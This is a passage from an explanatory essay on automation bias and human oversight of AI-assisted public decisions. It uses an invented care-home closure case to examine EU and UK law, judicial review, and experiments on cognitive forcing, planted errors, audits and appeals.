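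Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the care-home case, the supplier could put a warning about automation bias on every brief while the council gave each officer 60 briefs a day. The warning would not help overloaded officers much. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, cite research suggesting that people under a heavy mental load may over-rely on a system even when they have little trust in it.

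Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest aim even when they are not overloaded. Missing the nurse's report would be an omission error, and training about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in Skitka and Mosier's experiment. The duty to help overseers understand a system's limits could do more. If the supplier told officers that the system searches only under a home's current name, they would have a specific reason to search under the previous one.

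The Act goes further when police or others use AI to identify someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. At least two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Pairs made as many errors as individuals in the Skitka experiment, but two people who check separately may do better than two who work together.

Enforcing Article 14 will be hard. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would need some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, but many decisions have no identifiable right answer, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out. They suggest that harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines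 on applying Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements. These could specify, for instance, whether a written warning is enough or a provider has to test how many errors reviewers catch.

Many AI-prepared decisions will fall outside Article 14. The Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. The Act lists sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and a decision to close a licensed business does not clearly fall within any of them. Even in a listed area, a system that performs only a "preparatory task" can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not profile people. A supplier might describe a brief-writing system this way. But the exemption depends partly on whether the system materially influences the outcome, so the supplier would have to argue that the brief has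 little effect on the officer even though it recommends closure.

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to systems in the listed areas from August 2026, but the EU adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

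### "Meaningful" involvement in Brussels and London

The EDPS has described oversight that is more than a formality, but expressly offers no legal interpretation. Its practical advice is that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions by itself and build effective oversight around it. Under the CJEU's judgment, by contrast, heavy reliance can make the processing unlawful.

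Both approaches depend on recognising heavy reliance, which is difficult, as the EDPS's own example shows. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but officers could also have agreed with the ratings often because they were usually sound.

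The UK replaced Article 22 with its own test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means evaluating people automatically from their personal data. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act allows more automated decisions than Article 22 did, provided that people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records.

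This wording rules out a signature that makes no difference, but "meaningful" is nearly as open to interpretation as "effective". Attention to profiling helps with a credit score but hardly at all with a brief, which can leave out a document without evaluating anyone. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already provided some of the detail before the Act. In its guidance on AI, it told reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, look at the data behind it and consider additional factors, and not to apply recommendations routinely. An officer who followed this advice would open the file. Considering additional factors matters too, because the system's data never included the records under the previous owner's name.

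The SCHUFA judgment does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account. A UK court could therefore focus on what the lender's employee did with the score, a question the CJEU did not have to answer.

### Challenging an official who followed the machine

Judicial review lets people ask a court to examine whether a public body acted lawfully. The claimant doesn't need to show that the body used their personal data, so a company that runs a care home can bring a claim. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that several established grounds for judicial review in English law could apply to automation bias, although courts had not yet used them for this purpose when they wrote. The table applies those grounds to the invented case.

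| Ground | The home's argument | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to take account of relevant considerations | The officer ignored the nurse's report | The home must show that the law required the officer to consider it |
| Fettering discretion | The officer followed the recommendation without exercising judgement | The home must show how the officer reached the decision |
| Duty of inquiry | The officer did not find out enough about the missed doses | Courts give authorities considerable freedom to decide how much to investigate |
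| Error of fact | The brief treated blank entries as missed doses | Whether staff gave the doses is itself in dispute |

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a precedent on fettering, a minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract minerals from certain farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed his decision because he had in effect let a colleague make it. The home could argue that the officer similarly let an AI system decide. That would be harder to prove, because the minister had written his policy down, whereas an officer who reads the brief for an hour and then agrees with it leaves little evidence of having let the AI decide.

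Kazim and Tomlinson therefore expect some claims to be much simpler than others. If the home can show that the officer overlooked the nurse's report, the court does not need to know whether automation bias, haste or poor filing was to blame. A claim that officials have become too dependent on a system is harder to prove. It would probably rest on patterns across many decisions, such as adverse outcomes in every case the system marked high-risk, and public bodies may not collect or publish that data. Even with the data, the home would face the same problem as an auditor with an override rate.

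After a successful challenge, the council would usually have to decide again, and it could still close the home. In England and Wales, the court must also normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. This rule resembles the counterfactual test for formal review but works against the home. If an officer was determined to close the home whatever the evidence, the review was purely formal, but the council might use that determination to argue that the nurse's report would have changed nothing.

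### When oversight excuses a bad system

All these rules assume that better human involvement gives people better protection. Ben Green challenges this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that human overseers generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight anyway makes things worse because it makes flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable system by pointing to the person who checks it.

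Suppose an agency introduces a system that gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, expecting reviewers to catch 90 per cent of the errors and leave 20. If they catch half, 100 remain. Review has helped, but without the promise of review, the agency might have rejected the system.

The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS also describes an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, in which some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Such reviewers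 might not stop an organisation from discriminating, because they might share its reasons for doing so.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from the affected person, who under most current rules has to show that something went wrong.

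Defenders of oversight rules can reply that, besides human review, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their providers to manage risks. Imperfect reviewers also catch some errors, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, and a person facing a mistaken decision may care more about having it caught than about how the system gained approval. These replies are fair, but they don't resolve Green's point about evidence. An agency that doesn't know what share of errors its reviewers catch cannot know whether the review compensates for the system's mistakes or merely makes them look acceptable.

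### The reviewer as a crumple zone

Oversight rules can also shift blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and that this protects the system and its makers.

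The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is a hard case for this idea. An Uber self-driving car hit the pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American accident investigators criticised the driver, but also found that Uber had not done enough to keep her attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was at fault, but Uber had also given her a monotonous monitoring job that people are known to do badly. The criminal case dealt only with her part in the death.

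The care-home officer could end up in a similar position. If a newspaper found the nurse's report after the thirty residents had moved, the council could truthfully say that the officer had the full file one click away. But that answer would leave out who had bought the system, set the caseload and decided that briefs need not list the documents they omitted.

The law often holds organisations responsible, which partly answers Elish. The GDPR imposes its duties mainly on organisations, the AI Act on providers and deployers, and the defendant in judicial review is the public body, not the officer. The SCHUFA judgment moves responsibility from the person at the end of the process towards the company that prepared the score. Blame also does not always fall on the most junior person. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, many employees processed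 debt notices without properly reviewing them because managers put volume before accuracy. A royal commission later criticised ministers and senior officials most harshly.

Professional rules can still put the blame on the individual, as they did with the lawyers fined for citing nonexistent cases. Some of that blame is deserved, but fear of it can also make signing safer than objecting, as some of the Polish advisers apparently found.

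## Ways to make review real, and what they cost

If fear of blame makes signing feel safer than objecting, blaming officers after a bad decision may not improve the next review. A council could instead change what officers see, when they see the recommendation, how many cases they handle or what they are held responsible for. All of these changes take staff time, and some also lead officers to reject more correct recommendations.

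### Showing what the brief left out

Page references lead only to documents the system used, so the officer needs access to the rest of the file to find the nurse's report.

The system could list the documents that the brief does not cite. If the care-home file contains 90 documents and the brief cites 30, the list would give the date and author of each of the other 60, with a line about its contents. The officer could read it in about five minutes. The line about contents matters because the nurse's report has a vague title. An officer might skip "notes of a visit" but would probably open "compares medication charts with stock". However, the same system writes that line, so a poor description could hide the report again. The list also can't include records the search never found, such as those under the previous owner's name.

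A second brief arguing that the home should stay open could do more, because the system would have to look for evidence that residents received their medicines. Even a reminder of a specific rival view may help. In the experiment by Brenner and colleagues, one question about the other side's arguments greatly reduced the effect of hearing only one side.

A second brief opposing the recommendation doubles the reading, and a language model can generate a persuasive case for almost anything. If 95 per cent of recommendations are sound, 19 out of 20 opposing briefs will argue against a sound one. An officer who simply picks the more convincing brief may therefore make worse decisions than with the original brief alone. Using the opposing brief to choose which documents to open is safer.

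### Questions the reviewer has to answer

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that interrupt quick acceptance by making people think before they can continue. For example, a council could require officers to answer questions about a case before the software lets them sign.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions on 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. They planted errors in three of the tasks. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some answered no questions.

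People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But there was no reliable difference in over-reliance between people who looked for assumptions and people who answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, those who looked for assumptions were less likely to judge the work correctly than those who answered no questions. The experiment is therefore weak support for employers adding such questions.

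The questions were about the AI's plan, so people could answer them using only what the AI had prepared. Questions that an officer can answer only from the sources might work better, though this experiment did not test them. To answer "How many of the 37 doses did the inspectors say residents had missed?", the officer would have to go to the inspectors' report and would find that the inspectors could not tell. Asking "Has anyone compared the charts with the stock?" might lead the officer to the nurse.

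Each question might take five minutes, and someone has to write it. The system that wrote the brief is a poor choice because its questions would probably be about things already in the brief. Experienced inspectors could write a few questions for every case about medicines, but officers who saw the same questions every week might learn to answer them without looking at the case.

### Judging before seeing the answer

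Another form of forcing is to withhold the recommendation until reviewers have had a chance to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75 per cent of the meals.

Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table combines the results for these three forcing designs and gives the share of meals for which people found the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

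| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also appear to have used correct suggestions less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out this trade-off. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment is no evidence that recording a judgement works better than waiting half a minute. People who enjoy effortful thinking got most of the benefit.

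A later experiment separated the judgements people made before seeing the AI's answer from those they made afterwards. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI system assessed two cases correctly and the third incorrectly.

In the third case, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged first were right before they saw the AI's assessment, and 43.2 per cent were right afterwards. Among people who saw the AI's assessment first, 34.2 per cent were right after confirming or changing it, which was not a statistically significant difference from 43.2 per cent. Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong assessment. Most of those who were wrong chose "medium" instead, which suggests that the AI made them doubt a correct judgement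 without convincing them of the opposite.

A council that adopts this design should therefore keep a record of the officer's first judgement and have a colleague look at cases where it differs from the final one.

Medical trials have tested similar arrangements with language models. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors became more accurate whether they made a diagnosis before consulting the system or used it while they worked, but some abandoned a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong suggestion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders of consultation with 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI's opinion came first, 82 per cent when the clinician's did, and 75 per cent with conventional resources.

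In that trial, putting the human first also had an unexpected drawback, in that the AI often repeated the clinician's ideas despite instructions to reason independently, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered second, and 3 per cent when it answered first. An officer may mistake such repetition for confirmation. The council should therefore withhold the officer's first judgement from the system until the system has finished its own work.

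Judging first and other kinds of forcing do not always help professionals. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

A council can at least make the step harder to skip. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) proposes adding steps that only a person may complete, so that the software cannot continue until someone has done so. The paper does not test the idea. The software can require an entry, but an officer could still type "seems serious" and move on without thinking it through.

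### Evidence without a recommendation

A system can also leave out the recommendation. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that decision-support systems should give people evidence for and against several hypotheses, including their own. People would then have no recommendation to accept or reject, and would be less likely to fix on one explanation.

In the care-home case, the system might set out the evidence for two hypotheses: that staff missed the doses, and that they gave them but did not sign. This would change what the system searches for as well as what the officer reads. A system looking for evidence that staff gave the doses has good reason to select the nurse's comparison of the charts with the stock. Someone would still have to think of the second hypothesis.

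Miller's paper argues for the approach but does not test it. It recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions where people have time to explore, which fits the care home better than a queue of parking permits.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, writing for INSEAD Knowledge, describe an experiment that tested a related idea with about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, a highly accurate AI system showed the players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only alerted them to those moments. They also played games without help.

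Players did better with either signal than on their own. Seeing the best move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. A signal to think helped less at first, but players also did better afterwards. This signal gave expert players over 70 per cent of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players gained less from it.

For an officer, the equivalent would be a note saying "check whether staff gave these doses", with no recommendation. The chess results suggest that such a note would suit an experienced inspector better than a new one. But the chess advice was reliable, so the experiment does not show whether a signal to think protects people from bad advice. Also, a system that does not recognise the blank entries as a problem could not send the signal.

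One experiment counts against the assumption that less direct advice leads to better judgement. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support the patient's circulation. Five experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

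| Advice | Doctors who chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

Doctors did best with a single recommendation, although it was usually poor. When it was, they tended to choose a similar but better treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the recommendation made doctors reconsider the case, while the lists took up attention they could have given to the patient. One doctor found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

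The only statistically reliable difference was between giving one recommendation and giving options to avoid, and no kind of advice was reliably better or worse than no advice. The options also came without the evidence for and against them that Miller proposes. The doctors were specialists who had the details of the case, so they could use a weak recommendation as a starting point. Doing so would be much harder for an officer with only a three-page brief.

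### Workload, planted errors and accountability

A council can give reviewers more time per case by assigning them fewer cases, but staffing costs rise quickly. For the reviewer with 60 cases a day, allowing 24 minutes per case instead of 8 would require two more reviewers. The doctors in the sepsis experiment improved on weak advice despite taking a median of 106 seconds per case, so more time probably helps most when the reviewer has to open a file to find the problem.

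When errors are rare, a reviewer who never finds one has little reason to keep looking, even with more time. Planted errors give reviewers a reason. Airport security services use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tested a similar idea in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more targets later, when targets were rare. People miss rare targets largely because they become less willing to report one, and the practice made them more willing again. Reviewers who are more willing to report errors will probably also raise more false alarms, so a council that plants errors should count how many sound briefs its officers reject.

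Planted errors also let the council measure the detection rate, which it cannot get from ordinary records, but a small number of them gives only a rough figure. If an officer catches 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent, so the council might need to combine results from several officers. It would also need errors that resemble real ones, including omissions, and a reliable way to withdraw each false brief before anyone acts on it.

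What officers are held accountable for also matters. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students doing a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Training about automation bias reduced only commission errors. Accountability reduced omission errors too, perhaps because it made students check their gauges even when the aid gave no prompt.

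The students could find every problem on those gauges, but the officer would have to look beyond the brief. Holding people accountable for accuracy also requires someone to work out the right answer afterwards, at least for a sample of cases.

### Telling officials what to check

Many organisations tell staff to check AI output without saying what to look for. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, 2026) offers more specific guidance for politicians and officials who use chatbots to inform decisions. Helming and Marsh wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems.

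Under the guidelines, staff should treat a chatbot's output as a first draft that reflects choices they did not make, and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. One named person is responsible for the work. Another checks a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the responsible person accepted and which other ways of framing the issue they considered. If there is no record, the checker sends the work back.

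Checking facts is not enough, as an invented example shows. An official asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion, and it recommends charging drivers. When the official asks about limiting costs for low-income commuters, it recommends better public transport. Both answers are defensible, but the first depends on taking "best" to mean "most efficient". If the official lists who has an interest in the issue and what the trade-offs are before using the chatbot, the checker can see what changed afterwards and ask why.

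The guidelines also recommend changing one part of a prompt to see whether the answer changes. An official can name a different audience, or remove the name of an argument's source to see if the chatbot judges the argument differently. If several people receive similar answers, they should treat the similarity as shared influence rather than independent agreement. The team periodically checks a sample of outputs and records for recurring faults.

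These checks are practical, but Helming and Marsh do not report testing whether the checks help people find errors. A record can also become another formality. The guidelines are for officials who write the prompts themselves, but the care-home officer receives a finished brief and would need to be able to question the system.

They also list extracting data from documents into a table as work that does not need the full process, although someone should still verify the data. In the care-home case, a step like that caused serious trouble. Counting 37 blank entries looks like routine extraction, but calling them "missed doses" assumes an answer to the question the whole decision depends on.

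### Redesigning the care-home review

The council could combine three of these measures. The times below are estimates for an officer who reads 250 words a minute.

| Measure | Added time | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| The officer reads ten pages of the inspectors' findings and records a view before seeing the recommendation | 20 minutes | The officer would see that the inspectors did not know whether residents had received the doses |
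| The system gives evidence for and against two explanations of the blank entries, and the officer opens the best source for each | 15 minutes | The system would have to search for evidence that staff gave the doses, which could lead to the nurse |
| The officer reads the list of 60 uncited documents and opens five | 20 minutes | The officer could still find the nurse's report if the system overlooked it again |

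The total is 55 minutes, which fits into the officer's afternoon. None of the measures would recover the records under the previous owner's name or the telephone call that nobody wrote up. To get that information, the council would have to correct the search and have the officer ring the inspector.

Whether an extra 55 minutes of review is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose rehousing thirty people takes the council 300 hours of work. Even ignoring the harm to residents, the review would save as much time as it takes if it prevented one mistaken closure in about 330 cases. If a mistake about a parking permit takes two hours to correct, the review would have to prevent one in almost every second case to break even. Applying it to all 60 cases in a reviewer's day would add 55 hours of work, which would require nearly seven more reviewers.

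### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

All these measures try to make decisions depend more on human judgement. If the AI is usually right and the reviewer is less reliable, that could make the decisions worse.

The formula for the override rate helps to show when. Let *p* again be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false override rate. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

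*pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*

The skilled reviewer in the earlier example helps only if more than about 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong. A remedy can increase *D* and still do harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that forcing raises this reviewer's detection rate from 50 to 60 per cent but the false override rate from about 0.5 to 2 per cent. Missed errors fall from 25 to 20, but wrongly rejected recommendations rise from 5 to 19, so total mistakes rise from 30 to 39.

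Experiments suggest this is a real danger. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Working together tended to improve on both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to make results worse than the AI's alone when the AI was more accurate.

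The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few of them tested modern language models, but later studies give similar reasons for caution. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the trial by Everett and colleagues did not show that clinicians working with AI did better than the AI alone. It also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which doctors with language models did better on average than doctors without them, though the size of the gain varied and the analyses had substantial risks of bias.

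In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The researchers conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to a person alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI help. *Putting a human in the loop* reports that letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them more willing to use it but reduced accuracy.

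This evidence contradicts the general claim that more human judgement is better, but it does not show that a council should let its system close care homes. A system that is more accurate on average can be less accurate in difficult cases. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested their system on the records of 6,928 patients, and its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions. But the advantage shrank significantly, and may have disappeared, in cases where the plausible treatments varied widely. In the experiment, which used difficult cases, the doctors improved on the system's advice.

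A reviewer can also add information the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not. The care-home officer could improve the decision by ringing the nurse, even if the officer judges the brief less well than the system does. This is a reason to use the officer's time to find new evidence rather than to form a second opinion on the same three pages.

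The council may not know whether its officers or the system are more accurate. A lender eventually learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but the council will never learn what would have happened to residents if it had left a closed home open. It could ask experts to decide a sample of cases from the full files, then compare the officers' and the system's decisions with theirs. Experts also make mistakes, but without some comparison like this, no one can claim that either the officers or the system are more accurate.

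### Checking the system instead of each case

Where tests show that reviewers add more mistakes than they remove, an organisation could stop reviewing every case, if the law allows. It could instead test the system before using it, audit a sample of its decisions and let people appeal. Reviewers would then do fewer but much more thorough checks.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions and reviews each for 8 minutes, which takes 133 hours. In the same time, auditors could spend four hours on each of 33 randomly chosen cases, opening the sources, ringing people and looking for records the system missed. The table gives the chance that the sample includes at least one case with a particular fault.

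| Share of decisions with the fault | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 15% | over 99% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

Audits are therefore good at finding common faults, such as the search by current names, which affected 15 per cent of homes in the earlier example. They rarely find isolated errors, such as the omission of the nurse's report, and when they do, it may be too late to help the residents.

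Appeals can catch some of these errors, because the people affected, such as the home's manager, may know what the brief left out. But appealing takes time, knowledge and confidence, and people usually appeal only against decisions that hurt them. If the system wrongly recommended leaving a dangerous home open, the manager would have no reason to appeal, and the residents might never learn that there had been a decision.

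The timing of an appeal matters as much as the right to make one. A driver who wins an appeal over a parking permit can still get the permit, only a few weeks late. Frail residents who have already moved may not be able to return, so their appeal would have to come before the home closes, with an officer ready to look at the evidence again.
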